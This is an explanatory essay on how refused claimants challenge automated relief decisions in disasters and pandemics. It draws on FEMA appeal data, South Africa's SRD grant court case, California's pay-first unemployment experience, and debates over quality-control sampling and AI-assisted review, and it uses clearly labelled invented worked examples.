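# Appeal and Redress for Automated Relief Decisions in Disasters and Pandemics

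## How relief is decided by machine and how a refusal is challenged

Disaster and pandemic relief is money or other help that governments and aid agencies give to people who have lost income, a home or belongings. These programmes often have to reach millions of people within weeks, so agencies let software settle many of the claims. In an automated eligibility decision, software pays or refuses relief without a person examining the case. It uses databases, rules or a predictive score, which is a number from a statistical model that estimates need or fraud risk from indirect data. These decisions can lead to wrongful refusals (exclusion errors), which turn away people who meet the rules, and wrongful payments (inclusion errors), which go to people who do not meet them, because of a mistake or fraud. A redress channel is any way for a refused or underpaid person to get the decision corrected.

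The Covid-19 pandemic brought the largest expansion of such programmes on record. Gentilini's World Bank study *Cash Transfers in Pandemic Times* (2022) counted 1.36 billion people who received at least one cash payment, about one person in six worldwide. Most of the programmes were new. Governments found recipients mainly through open registration, tax databases and social registries, which are standing lists of households that have applied for or might need support. They took 26 days on average to extend cash transfers to new people, and the fastest took two.

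### The path of a claim

*Adaptive Social Protection* (Smith and Bowen, 2024), a World Bank paper written as the pandemic began, divides the delivery of cash transfers into nine phases, from outreach to the closing of cases. When software decides a claim, redress mostly concerns six steps: registration, identity match, database checks, the rule or score, payment or refusal, and notice. An error at any step carries forward, and the claimant usually sees only the result.

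People apply for relief, or the agency selects them from data it already holds. Colombia used the second method for its Solidarity Income, which the government set up for three million people in about two weeks. Privacy International's *A year into the pandemic, welfare "innovation" continues to penalise the poor* describes how officials chose recipients by undisclosed criteria and told them by text message. Someone who is not selected this way has made no claim, and so may have no refusal to challenge. For people who do apply, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA, 2024) lists nine common reasons for finding an applicant ineligible. Unsent documents are first on the list, and other reasons include unverified identity, ownership and occupancy. In those cases, "ineligible" means that FEMA could not confirm a fact, not that it found the fact to be false.

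To check identity, software compares a name, an identity number or a phone number with an official register. *The digitalisation of social protection before and since the onset of Covid-19* (Lowe, 2022) reports that a pandemic grant in Bangladesh first reached fewer than half of its five million target households because some national identity cards and mobile numbers did not match. FEMA normally accepts one housing application per household, so it can also refuse an honest claimant as a duplicate because somebody else filed a fraudulent claim at the same address.

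A database check then compares the applicant's identity number with payroll, tax or benefit files. These checks catch wrongful payments. Lowe cites Thailand, where cross-checking removed 660,000 ineligible applicants from social programme lists in 2016. But the checks also repeat any errors in the files. Bolivia's Universal Grant was open to identity-card holders aged 18 to 60 who had no job and no other Covid-19 grant, and the government checked for employment by looking for pension fund contributions. According to Privacy International, this excluded over 200,000 people who had contributed before the pandemic and stopped when they lost their income, because they were still on the funds' registers. To correct their records, they had to visit the funds' offices in person at the height of the pandemic. Some were queuing for the third time a month before applications closed.

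Bolivia's problem came partly from outdated records and partly from a badly designed rule. More current records would have helped workers who had lost their jobs, but independent workers who had once contributed voluntarily needed a rule that checked for recent contributions instead of a name on a list. Rules can also lag behind events. Claims Journal (2006) reported that FEMA automatically sent refusal letters to people who applied before their county joined the official disaster area. As FEMA added counties, it automatically reviewed those refusals, and nobody had to apply again. The agency could do this because it knew which rule had produced each refusal.

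Claimants receive a notice after payment or refusal, and a poor notice can hide all the earlier errors. FEMA's letters give the reason for a refusal and recommend steps that may change it (FEMA, 2021). Colombian claimants had far less information. Privacy International's *Emergency Social Protection responses to Covid-19 around the world* found that the government had cross-checked 34 public and private databases, and that people could not correct their data in some of them because they did not know the databases existed. Nearly 17,000 records contained inconsistencies. Outsiders cannot establish how many people lost money as a result.

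### The routes to a corrected decision

A refused claimant can seek redress in several ways, ranging roughly from the quickest and cheapest to the slowest. They differ in who decides and in how far that person can change the original decision.

| Route | Who decides | What it can change | What it usually leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected application | The agency, often by running the same software again | A missing or mistaken fact in the claim | Errors in outside databases; the rule |
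| Reconsideration | The agency that made the first decision | The outcome, if staff look at new evidence | The rule |
| Appeal | A person or body with power to replace the first decision | The outcome and the findings of fact | The rule; other people's refusals |
| Ombudsman or legal aid | An ombudsman investigates and recommends; a legal aid lawyer argues the claimant's case | Delay, unfair handling, faults common to many cases | Payment itself, which neither can normally order |
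| Court | A judge | The lawfulness of the decision and of the rule behind it | Hardship during the lawsuit |

In practice, an appeal can also be a reconsideration, as it is at FEMA, which reviews its own decisions. FEMA defines an appeal as a written request to review the file again, in which the applicant can add new information. It accepts appeals over eligibility, the amount or type of help, late applications and demands to return money. After the storms and floods of June 2021, it required a signed letter within 60 days of the decision, with the registration number on every page. Somebody outside the household could write the letter if the applicant authorised it. Useful evidence included utility bills to prove occupancy, or a contractor's written bid to dispute an inspector's finding that a home was safe.

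*Establish appeals and complaints mechanisms that support accountability*, guidance from the United Nations commission for Asia and the Pacific (ESCAP), proposes three tiers. The payment provider handles lost cards, the scheme's administrators handle complaints about its processes, and an ombudsman or human rights commission is the last resort. It recommends that appeals and complaints be free at every tier and that reviewers neither run the scheme nor pay the money. *Grievance Redressal Mechanisms (GRM) in Social Protection Delivery Systems*, a World Bank presentation by Tesliuc and Guven, describes how cases usually move from community level through local offices to national institutions, and may end with an ombudsman.

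All of this works for a claimant who has a document to show, but it works poorly for the Bolivian freelancer, because no document can change a rule. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of public-sector AI, classifies ways of challenging a system by whether people act alone or together and whether they go through the courts. A badly designed rule calls for collective action, in or out of court, because a successful individual appeal leaves the next applicant facing the same test.

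Many programmes send appeals and complaints to the same desk. Open Government Partnership's *Grievance Redress Mechanisms in the Public Sector* (2022) defines a grievance redress mechanism as an institutional process for complaining about services that people should have received and for seeking redress. That definition covers both, but they need different responses. An appeal disputes who is entitled and to how much, and it ends in a new decision. A complaint concerns late payment, a distant pay point, a rude official or a broken cash machine, and the remedy is better service. Sorting them takes care because claimants often cannot tell which one applies. A Bangladeshi household that went unpaid because its phone number failed the identity match, for example, might well have reported a delay.

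### What makes a decision contestable

Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and obtain a different one if the first was wrong. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of public submissions on an AI discussion paper, found no consensus on how much the term should cover, although the submissions treated it as a protection for individuals and most stressed human review.

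Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, choose a narrow definition: information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that the decision-maker revoke a decision. They also distinguish evidence that is enough to trigger a review from the stronger evidence that is enough to overturn the decision. In relief work, a bank statement with no salary since March might reasonably open a review of a refusal for "employment", even if the agency wants the employer's confirmation before it reverses the refusal. An agency that demands the stronger proof before opening a review will turn away good cases without examining them.

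Information alone is too thin a test for relief, however. A claimant may know exactly which payroll entry sank the claim and still find no office that will accept the proof. Huang and Grote treat such institutions as background conditions. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) builds them into its test, which asks whether a person can see how to challenge a decision, obtain a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an intelligible explanation and remedy. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, gives a finer breakdown of failure:

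- the person receives no reason;
- the person receives a reason but no evidence with which to check it;
- evidence exists but no forum will hear it;
- the forum has no clear standard for success;
- the challenge succeeds and nothing changes.

Stewart examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions in benefits and six other fields. Among the cases that had ended, claimants with at least partial access to the evidence won 101 of 109, and claimants without it won one of 11. The second group is very small, and Stewart warns that strong cases may attract both evidence and lawyers, so the gap does not show how access would affect an ordinary claimant's chances.

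*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) separates contestability from recourse. Recourse accepts the decision and advises the person how to qualify next time, for instance by paying off a loan, while contestability starts from the possibility that the decision is wrong. Recourse is of little use after a flood, because eligibility usually depends on where someone lived and what they lost on a past date. The paper proposes three grounds for reversing a decision, two of which match errors in handling a relief claim. Incorrect data about the person covers the stale record and the mistaken identity, and overlooked evidence that outweighs the original data covers the missing document. The third ground, conflicting predictions from equally good models, arises only with predictive scores. All three hold the agency to its own principles,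 so they cannot be used to challenge a badly designed rule.

### Why an emergency is different

Ordinary benefit systems make the same errors, but an emergency produces more of them and leaves less time to correct them. Records go out of date just when the agency needs them. A payroll file from the month before a lockdown, for example, lists as employed the people whom the lockdown put out of work. Lowe notes that pandemic programmes in Ecuador, Colombia and South Africa often relied on limited or outdated information. The rules are also new, so neither claimants nor reviewers have past cases to guide them.

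Smith and Bowen argue that, to act quickly after a shock, agencies should tolerate inclusion errors and correct exclusion errors rapidly, though they add that widespread wrongful payment can use up money that should have gone to people in greater need. A programme that decides quickly on poor data therefore needs redress as part of its design. But a shock also brings more recipients and so more grievances, and without extra staff, a backlog of undecided cases forms. After the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, the government added a toll-free number and a text service for grievances, but people generally preferred to speak to their village or ward secretaries, who were already overworked, partly because they were handing out the emergency payments.

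Programmes are also short. Gentilini found that pandemic cash transfers lasted 4.5 months on average. A claimant who used all of a 60-day appeal window like FEMA's would file after more than two-fifths of such a programme had passed. Many households cannot wait that long, and back pay months later does not undo what they do in the meantime. According to Smith and Bowen, when help fails to arrive, poor families take children out of school, borrow at high interest and sell the assets they earn a living from.

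### An invented example: one million claims

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an agency receives 1,000,000 claims, of which 600,000 are eligible. The software wrongly refuses 10% of the eligible claimants and wrongly pays 5% of the ineligible ones. One in five refused claimants appeals, and this rate is the same for correct and wrong refusals.

| | Eligible | Ineligible | Total |
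|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 600,000 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Paid | 540,000 | 20,000 | 560,000 |
| Refused | 60,000 | 380,000 | 440,000 |
| Refused, and appeal | 12,000 | 76,000 | 88,000 |
| Refused, and do not appeal | 48,000 | 304,000 | 352,000 |

The software gets 92% of its decisions right, and the agency still faces 88,000 appeals. If reviewers judge every appeal correctly, they change 12,000 decisions, so the overturn rate (the share of decided appeals that end in the applicant's favour) is about 14%. An official who watched only that rate might conclude that the software was doing well, because the appeal statistics leave out 48,000 eligible people who have gone without relief.

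Better software would reduce the harm much more than the workload. Halving wrongful refusals to 30,000 would cut appeals only from 88,000 to 82,000, because most appellants are people the software correctly refused. If half of the original 60,000 wrongful refusals came from one outdated payroll file, 6,000 of those 30,000 people would appeal and win, one case at a time. A bulk correction, in which the agency reopens every decision that shares one cause of error whether or not the people affected appealed, would also reach the other 24,000.

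## Five views of how wrongful refusals should be put right

People who run, study and challenge relief programmes disagree about whether bulk correction or some other remedy for wrongful refusals should come first. The sharpest disagreement is in a South African court case over the Social Relief of Distress grant, in which the government and the campaigners who sued it hold opposite views of what an appeal is for. The government introduced the grant in May 2020 as pandemic relief, and it now pays R370 a month to about eight million adults with less than R624 a month to live on. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case in August 2026. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court had not ruled by 25 November. American officials and legal scholars have variously argued for paying before checking, managing accuracy across all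 decisions, and using AI both to decide claims and to review the results.

### Strict checks by machine, with the appeal as a safeguard

South Africa's National Treasury argued that the state can spend only what it raises in tax, that borrowing merely postpones the tax, and that any increase in grants must come out of other spending. Twala (2025) summarises these submissions in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, the High Court judgment that went against the government. Social grants already cost R250 billion a year. The government has estimated that as many as 18.3 million people in the eligible age group fall below the grant's income limit, while the 2024/25 budget of R33.6 billion covered about eight million. Paying the other ten million or so would add roughly R46 billion a year at the current rate.

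Because money is short, Treasury wants strict checks. One of these is bank verification, an automated check of the money coming into an applicant's account. Treasury called it an invaluable reform, saying no other method could prove individual income as reliably. It argued that without bank verification the grant would in effect become universal and go to people who did not need it. Treasury also defended counting gifts and loans as income, and estimated that ignoring them would cost up to R60 billion a year.

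The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA), which runs the grant, bases its argument mainly on the number of people involved. Its counsel, Herman van Eeden, told the Supreme Court of Appeal that about 15 million people were on the grant's system, and that replacing the software with staff would lead to "administrative paralysis". Damons (2026), in *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, also reports his argument that the state needs fast verification because it awards the grant one month at a time.

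Treasury's counsel, Gilbert Marcus, told the judges that no system dealing with millions of applications is perfect and that "some compromises have to be made". Van Eeden accepted that outdated records could exclude people wrongly, and he offered the appeal as the remedy. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports his account of the process, in which SASSA tells applicants why it refused them, they correct the record in the relevant database, and the appeal tribunal checks the databases again. This has an advantage for a monthly grant, because a corrected record also prevents the same refusal the next month.

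The state had conceded more in the High Court, where its lawyers accepted that the regulations were too narrow in barring applicants from submitting anything on appeal that they had not submitted with the application. Treasury then relied on a wider appeal to answer other complaints, arguing that a tribunal that could hear new evidence would settle cases where bank data contradicted a government database or a question on the form led to a mistaken refusal. A tribunal that only consulted the databases again could not settle such cases.

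### A fresh hearing on new evidence

The campaigners argue that checking the same data again repeats the first mistake. Two organisations brought the SRD court case: the Institute for Economic Justice, an economic policy think tank, and #PayTheGrants, which organises working-class communities around social security. The Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD court case synopsis* explains that bank verification records how much money arrived but not why. It counts as income money that the applicant is holding for a relative, maintenance meant for a child, and gifts from friends to somebody who has run out of food. The bank record is accurate in all these cases, so the applicant has nothing to correct. Only an explanation with some evidence can show that the money was not income.

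TimesLIVE's *Welfare algorithm is excluding too many of SA's poor, activists argue* (2025) describes Mtshali, who sells tomatoes in Soweto. SASSA had refused her more than six times, with the automated message "means income source identified". She thought the software had probably counted money that her family occasionally lent her. She went to her local SASSA office several times, and staff told her to appeal online.

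The monthly test also penalises people whose earnings vary. Suppose an applicant earns R900 in one month and nothing in the next two. Her average is R300 a month, less than half the limit, but she loses the grant for the month she worked.

Government databases fail because they are out of date. The Southern African Labour and Development Research Unit found in 2021 that the grant's unemployment data was one to two years old. Because people move in and out of work quickly, the unit estimated that 35% of eligible people, or about 4.5 million out of 13 million, could be wrongly rejected. The campaigners told the High Court that the state could not reasonably expect claimants to keep its databases up to date.

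Their counsel, Jason Brickhill, combined a similar estimate with the record of appeals. He said that applicants lodge about a million appeals a month and the tribunal refuses 99% of them, which he called a "massive red flag". A high refusal rate is weak evidence of error by itself, since even a perfect tribunal would refuse 86% of appeals in the invented example of a million claims. But if the software in that example wrongly refused a third of eligible people instead of a tenth, a perfect tribunal would grant about 34% of appeals. A success rate near 1% means that the South African error estimate is badly wrong, that eligible people hardly ever appeal, or that the tribunal is repeating the software's mistakes.

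The campaigners therefore want an appeal that admits new evidence. Twala agreed that the existing appeal was too narrow and described its replacement as "a complete rehearing of and fresh determination on the merits". The person hearing the case would look at the bank statement and the explanation together and could overrule the software.

A claimant can bring the right evidence to such a hearing only if the agency has explained why it refused the claim. The Global Center on AI Governance, a research group, makes this argument as a friend of the court, an outside party that the judges allow to assist them. In *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants*, Gaertner reports the Center's concern that automation without safeguards can be harmful and discriminatory. According to Roberts, the Center's counsel told the judges that an automated decision about survival support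 needs "individualised, intelligible reasons" and that a bare online rejection is not enough. Privacy International's accounts of Bolivia and Colombia lead to the same conclusion.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* adds a reason that would hold even if the software made few mistakes. People accept an unfavorable decision more readily when they can follow the reasons for it and have a real chance to contest it. Without reasons, even an accurate refusal looks arbitrary to the recipient. Where an agency cannot explain each decision in detail, the article allows substitutes, such as published principles for the whole system and short letters in plain language. It also recommends remedies that correct the rules as well as individual outcomes.

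One weakness of a hearing is delay. Twala thought that even a broader appeal would come too long after the application to protect applicants. Besides seeking hearings, the campaigners asked the court to limit "income" to regular money from work, business or investments, to let people apply at SASSA offices, and to make SASSA disregard bank verification until it had fixed the test. They also see the dispute as wider than one emergency grant. According to the Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), Treasury has used budget conditions to press SASSA into extending the same kind of verification to the rest of the grant system.

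The other weakness is the staff time required. Whether fresh hearings would cause the paralysis Van Eeden warns of depends on how long each one takes. A million appeals a month would occupy about 3,100 full-time reviewers at half an hour each, or about 520 at five minutes each. The number of appeals also depends partly on the rules, because SASSA decides eligibility afresh every month and one wrongly refused person can therefore lodge twelve appeals a year. A ruling that held for several months would reduce the number of appeals without denying anyone a hearing.

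### Paying first and checking afterwards

Even with a fair hearing, the claimant has no money until it ends. Another approach is for the agency to pay first and look for mistakes afterwards. Smith and Bowen's advice to tolerate inclusion errors (paying ineligible people) after a shock and quickly correct exclusion errors (refusing eligible people) supports this order. The United States tried it in 2020, when federal guidance led California to begin paying unemployment claims before confirming that claimants were eligible.

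California's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office reported in a 2022 brief that unemployment claims rose from about 40,000 in a normal week to an average of 500,000 a week in the first two months of the pandemic. Software at the Employment Development Department, the state's unemployment agency, could settle many claims alone, but it sent about 40% of them to staff, often because of incomplete information or minor discrepancies in identity details. Staff could process about 2,000 of these claims a day at first, but 24,000 a day arrived from May to July.

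In July 2020 the governor set up a "strike team" to investigate the delays. It concluded that the checks were a large part of the problem. Staff found one fraudulent claim for every 500 they flagged for closer review. The team's report described "a culture of allowing fear of fraud to trump all other considerations", and recommended that the department justify each anti-fraud practice with evidence of the fraud it caught and the burden it placed on honest claimants. This is the strongest argument for paying first. A check that delays hundreds of people to catch one cheat may do more harm than the fraud it prevents, and an agency can't tell whether it does unless it counts the delays.

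The strike team objected to slow checks that caught very little, but it did not want to abolish checks. It also recommended an automated identity tool that compared a claimant's photo or video with their identity documents and let the department settle more claims without staff.

Opponents of paying first can point to a new federal programme for self-employed workers that ran at the same time. California estimates that $18.7 billion of the benefits it paid under that programme may have gone to fraud, or 94% of all suspected unemployment fraud in the state during the pandemic. The Legislative Analyst's Office gives three causes: claimants could backdate a claim to the day they lost work, so a first payment could reach several thousand dollars; the department had no payroll records to check claims against; and no former employer could contradict a claim. The office thought that fraud in the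 ordinary state programme, which had both kinds of check, might have been as low as $100 million out of $35 billion.

The contrast suggests that paying first is much safer where the agency already holds an independent record of the claimant and the first payment is small. California's remedy is consistent with this. When the state stopped backdating claims automatically, fraudulent applications fell sharply, and honest new applicants could still receive their weekly benefit. But later in 2020 the department suspended 1.1 million claims without notice, more than half of which were legitimate.

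When an agency pays claims before checking eligibility, appeals are still needed, but they come after payment and concern whether the claimant must return the money. The California State Auditor noted that the department still had to determine eligibility for the claims it had fast-tracked. A family that has already spent the payment on rent may find a demand for repayment nearly as hard to bear as a refusal.

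### Managing accuracy across the whole system

An appeal corrects a single refusal, and only if the claimant asks. Jerry Mashaw, an American administrative lawyer, based a theory on that limitation in *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974). Due process is the US constitutional guarantee that the state will follow fair procedures before it takes something from a person. The Supreme Court applied it to welfare in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), requiring a hearing before officials cut off a recipient's benefits. Lawyers came to think of fairness in benefits as something like a court hearing.

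Mashaw thought that relying on appeals served benefit claimants badly. According to *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026), he argued that appeals are burdensome and reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors. He saw accuracy, fairness and speed as properties of the whole system, better protected by continuous monitoring than by correcting individual cases afterwards. He proposed that due process should require agencies to provide a working system of quality control as well as a hearing.

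The arithmetic of sampling supports his view. In the invented example, the software refused 440,000 claims, 60,000 of them wrongly. If the agency picked 1,000 refusals at random and reviewed them thoroughly, it would expect to find about 136 mistakes, and could infer with 95% confidence that the total number of wrongful refusals was between roughly 51,000 and 69,000. About 68 of the 136 would trace back to the same outdated payroll file. The agency would therefore learn the size of the problem and find the largest cause to correct in bulk from 1,000 reviews, compared with 88,000 appeals.

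Some wrongful refusals also occur without a faulty record or rule. Daw and colleagues studied Missouri's food-aid call centre, which was so congested that many applicants could not complete a compulsory interview and lost their claims for that reason alone. They call this "emergent arbitrariness", meaning unfair results that arise from the interaction of demand and delay. They contrast it with *Barry v. Lyon*, where an automated match added an unlawful condition and the state could repair the fault by removing the match. Fixing a congested phone line requires changes to staffing, call length or the rules about when people must call, which an appeal tribunal does not normally control.

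Quality control can also fail, and the best-known evidence comes from research on mass adjudication, the deciding of individual cases in very large numbers. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020), David Ames, Cassandra Handan-Nader, Daniel Ho and colleagues studied the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits. The board had staff review a random sample of its decisions and reported accuracy rates above 90%. Ames and colleagues found that the reviews had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often a court reversed the board. They attributed this to the programme's design, in which officials had adopted a standard of error that served the performance figures better than it served accuracy. This does not refute Mashaw, but it does mean that an agency's own accuracy rate is weak evidence unless outsiders can see how the agency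 defines a mistake.

A relief agency that samples only the claims it paid will find wrongful payments but miss wrongful refusals. Daw and colleagues note that federal quality control for food aid focuses on payment errors and does not measure how many eligible households give up before finishing an application.

Sampling can also miss rare faults. If a software error wrongly refused 200 of the 440,000 people in the example, a sample of 1,000 would include none of them about 63% of the time. Those 200 people would need a way to complain, both because sampling could miss the error and because they are owed more than a system that is accurate on average. A person who has lost their home in a flood can reasonably ask for a decision on their own claim, whatever the error rate is.

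### Using AI for decisions and for their review

Hearings and careful sampling take staff time, but some legal scholars think AI could reduce that time enough to use both at scale. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, starts from the "capability-accountability trap": governments need expertise and complex systems to handle complex problems, but the complexity makes their decisions hard for courts and citizens to check. The law has usually responded by requiring more records, reasons and disclosure. Caputo argues that each requirement helped, but together they have made government slow and even harder to follow. For example, changing one number in an American air-quality standard took three years and required officials to process 700,000 public comments.

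AI could loosen the trap, in his view, because it lowers the cost of understanding a large file. Agencies would use it to work through masses of claims, and courts and the public would use it to examine the results. In a relief programme, such software might find the payroll entry behind a refusal, explain it to the claimant in plain words and compare it with the documents that the claimant sends back. Caputo proposes three legal rules to keep this under control:

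- a "Model and System Dossier", in which the agency documents the purpose, testing, monitoring and versions of each AI system it uses;
- a trigger for fresh public procedure when an update to the system amounts to changing the rule it applies;
- "deference to audit", under which judges give weight to an agency's decisions if it has audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy.

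If a relief agency altered a bank test so that it counted family gifts as income, thousands of people would lose their eligibility without any change in the written regulations. Caputo's rule would treat the alteration as a change in the law that applies to them. He argues that one audit of a system can support many decisions, so the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the number of claims.

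Caputo writes about administration in general and accepts that agencies would have to test and monitor these tools in each field. The experience of the Board of Veterans' Appeals also shows a risk in his plan. If judges defer to audits, agencies have a reason to choose audits they will pass, so the plan depends on who sets the audit standards.

Aziz Huq, an American constitutional lawyer, considers the more basic objection that a person should decide matters this important. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) he examines four possible grounds for such a right: that people are more accurate, that claimants have an interest in taking part and receiving reasons, that machine decisions are not reasoned or individual enough, and that they cause wider social harm. He finds that none of them justifies a general right. He argues that the limits on machine decisions should depend on what the technology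 can and cannot do. Within those limits, he proposes "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a system designed and tested to take account of due process, privacy and equality.

Huq's argument has some force in relief, because the alternative to a machine is often a tired official with a few minutes for each file. But it does not answer the South African complaint, because a calibrated system can still lack the fact that decides a case, such as why a deposit arrived. The reviewer, human or machine, has to be able to receive that fact. The argument in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* also still applies, since a claimant may reject a correct decision if nobody with recognised authority has backed it.

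### Which approaches can work together

A programme could apply strict machine checks to everyone and give every refused person a fresh hearing. The two are easier to combine than the South African litigation suggests. The state conceded in the High Court that appeals should admit new evidence, and Twala accepted that a public benefit needs safeguards against fraud and waste, provided they are reasonable and fair. The practical dispute is over who would hear up to a million appeals a month.

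Sampling also finds common causes of error among people who never appeal, while appeals expose rare faults that a sample misses. To combine the two, an agency needs to record why it refused each claim and why any appeal succeeded. It can then search for everyone else with the same problem, much as FEMA reopened earlier refusals when it added counties to a disaster area.

Sampling could also make it cheaper to pay refused claimants before checking their claims. In the invented example, an agency that paid all of them would pay more than six ineligible people for each eligible one. If a sample showed that the old payroll file had caused 30,000 wrongful refusals and 10,000 correct ones, paying only that group would reach three eligible people for each ineligible one. California's strike team made a similar choice when it kept the quick automated checks and criticised the slow ones.

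AI fits most easily with sampling, because an audit is a form of quality control. It could also support a fresh hearing by sorting evidence and drafting reasons for a reviewer who can overrule the original decision. Replacing that reviewer with AI would require accepting Huq's position and setting aside the claimant's interest in a human answer.

Strict checking and paying first are much harder to combine, because they give opposite answers when the evidence is doubtful. An agency has to choose between them for each kind of doubt. Bulk correction can also exceed a fixed budget. South Africa's budget covered fewer than half of the people whom the government thought might fall below the income limit. An agency in that position cannot afford to pay everyone it wrongly refused, and has little reason to look for them. The campaigners allege that the government designed the barriers to keep numbers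 down. Twala found that the narrow reading of "income" was intended to save money by reducing the number of deserving recipients, and held it unlawful.

### Where the approaches part

Treasury's safeguard protects eligible people only if they use it, and Mashaw expected that most would not. But the share of wrongly refused people who appeal is hard to measure, because an agency does not know which of the people who did not appeal were eligible.

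The South African parties also disagree about what a review should examine. SASSA wants the tribunal to look at corrected databases, which keeps fraud difficult and makes each case quick. The campaigners want it to consider the claimant's explanation as well, because an accurate record can still lead to a wrong decision. Extra documents take time to read, so this choice largely determines whether reviewers can keep up. Van Eeden thinks human processing is impossible at this scale. Mashaw would try to prevent errors before they lead to appeals, and Caputo would give reviewers better tools.

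Strict checking leaves eligible people waiting without income, while paying first puts the loss on the public and perhaps later on claimants who have to repay. California's figures suggest that the public loss depends heavily on the size of the first payment and the records available to check it, so the better approach may differ between a small monthly grant and a large back payment.

The law may rule out some of these choices before anyone compares their costs. Twala held that safeguards cannot lawfully be used to reduce the number of eligible people, while Treasury maintains that judges intrude on decisions that belong to the rest of government when they direct spending on grants. In the United States, the individual hearing that *Goldberg* required fits poorly with Mashaw's duty to manage a system, because a court can more easily order a hearing for a named person than order an agency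 to be accurate.

Caputo and Huq leave open whether software can reliably catch the mistakes of other software. If both programs read the same outdated payroll file, they will make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation. A useful machine reviewer would need evidence the first system lacked, and someone would have to compare its decisions with those of careful human reviewers before an agency relied on it to refuse anyone a second time.

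## Who challenges a refusal, and how often the challenge succeeds

Van Eeden describes appeals as a safeguard, while Mashaw thought them a poor guide to an agency's errors. Which view fits depends on how many wrongly refused people appeal and how often reviewers recognise the error. Agencies usually publish only the overturn rate, which is easy to misread.

### What an overturn rate measures

Call an appeal well founded if the applicant is entitled to the relief, or to more of it than the agency paid. If reviewers never grant an appeal that should fail, then:

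> overturn rate = share of appeals that are well founded × chance that the review detects a well-founded appeal

The same rate can therefore come from very different programmes. The figures below are invented.

| Share of appeals that are well founded | Chance of detection | Overturn rate | Eligible people still refused after 1,000 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 5% | 0 |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 50 |
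| 50% | 10% | 5% | 450 |

In the top row, nearly all the disputed refusals are correct. In the bottom row, half the appellants are eligible, but reviewers recognise only one in ten of those eligible, as might happen if they rechecked the same outdated payroll file. An official who knows only the 5% success rate can't tell these two programmes apart, and South Africa's rate of about 1% is ambiguous in the same way.

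An agency can find out which row of the table applies to it by re-examining a random sample of rejected appeals, with staff who phone the claimants and accept new documents. In a sample of 500, staff would find no mistakes in the top row, about 26 in the middle row and about 237 in the bottom row.

The identity leaves out appeals that reviewers grant by mistake, which raise the rate without helping any eligible person. It also leaves out people who never appeal, because the rate covers only those who did. Appeals correct a share of all wrongful refusals equal to the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, multiplied by the chance that the tribunal detects the error. In the earlier invented example of a million claims, one in five wrongly refused people appealed, so a perfect tribunal corrected only 20% of the wrongful refusals. A tribunal that detected half of the good cases would correct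 10%, or 6,000 out of 60,000.

### FEMA's refusals and appeals

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for the US Congress. Its report *Disaster Assistance* (2020) analysed all applications from 2016 to 2018 to FEMA's Individuals and Households Program, which pays for repairs, rent and other urgent needs. About 5.6 million people applied for FEMA help in those years, and the agency referred 4.4 million of them to the programme.

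| Outcome | Applicants |
|---|---|
| Eligible | almost 2 million |
| Ineligible | about 1.7 million |
| No decision, because insurance documents were missing | almost 450,000 |
| Application withdrawn | over 260,000 |

The eligible group includes about 318,000 people who received only a one-off $500 payment for urgent needs and did not pursue their claim further. FEMA can withdraw an application itself if a signature is missing or staff cannot reach the applicant, so "withdrawn" does not always mean that the applicant gave up.

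The most common reason for refusal was insufficient damage, which applied to 36% of all referred applicants. FEMA refuses on this ground if it finds less than $50 of damage or if the damage does not affect whether people can live in the home. Another 15% had not sent evidence of their losses, and 7% had not made contact with the inspector. An applicant could receive more than one of these findings. Software calculates awards and, where it can, confirms identity and ownership from public records, but a human inspector usually made the damage finding. FEMA's record is therefore evidence about appeals at a very large scale, but only partly about decisions made by software.

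About 153,000 people appealed, or 3.5% of the referred applicants, and 30.2% of those who appealed won. Some appellants had already received money and wanted more. Even if FEMA had refused every appellant outright, they would be only about 9% of the 1.7 million people it found ineligible.

The 30% success rate suggests that many more refusals could have been corrected. If FEMA's reviewers granted no bad appeals, at least 30% of appellants had a good case. If the reviewers also detected only three in four good cases, about 40% did. But only about 46,000 people won their appeals, compared with 1.7 million refusals. If one in ten of those refusals was wrong, a rate invented for illustration, appeals corrected at most about 27% of the wrongful refusals.

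People who appeal may have stronger cases than people who don't, so the 30% may not apply to everyone else. Better evidence about the others comes from Puerto Rico, where many homeowners could not prove ownership as FEMA required after Hurricanes Irma and Maria. In November 2018 FEMA assigned 75 staff to contact more than 20,000 survivors whose claims were stuck for that reason. It then approved almost $34 million for about 11,000 of them. This one outreach effort, aimed at a single cause of error, helped more than half as many people as the roughly 18,000 who won appeals in Puerto Rico during the three years GAO studied. The success rate would probably be lower elsewhere, because these claims were pending rather than finally refused and FEMA had chosen a problem it could solve.

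Other people lost money without receiving a refusal they could dispute. FEMA sent many applicants to the Small Business Administration, a federal lender, and would not consider paying for their ruined belongings until the lender had turned them down or approved only part of a loan. About 1.7 million people did not complete the loan application. Officials told GAO that many survivors had not understood that they needed to apply for a loan to get a grant. Nearly 40,000 of those who did not apply reported incomes under $25,000 and had losses, worth about $60 million in all, that FEMA had verified by inspection. FEMA could have found them by searching its own files. It dropped the loan requirement in March 2024, according to GAO's *Disaster Assistance High-Risk Series*, published in April 2026.

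### How FEMA's letters discouraged appeals

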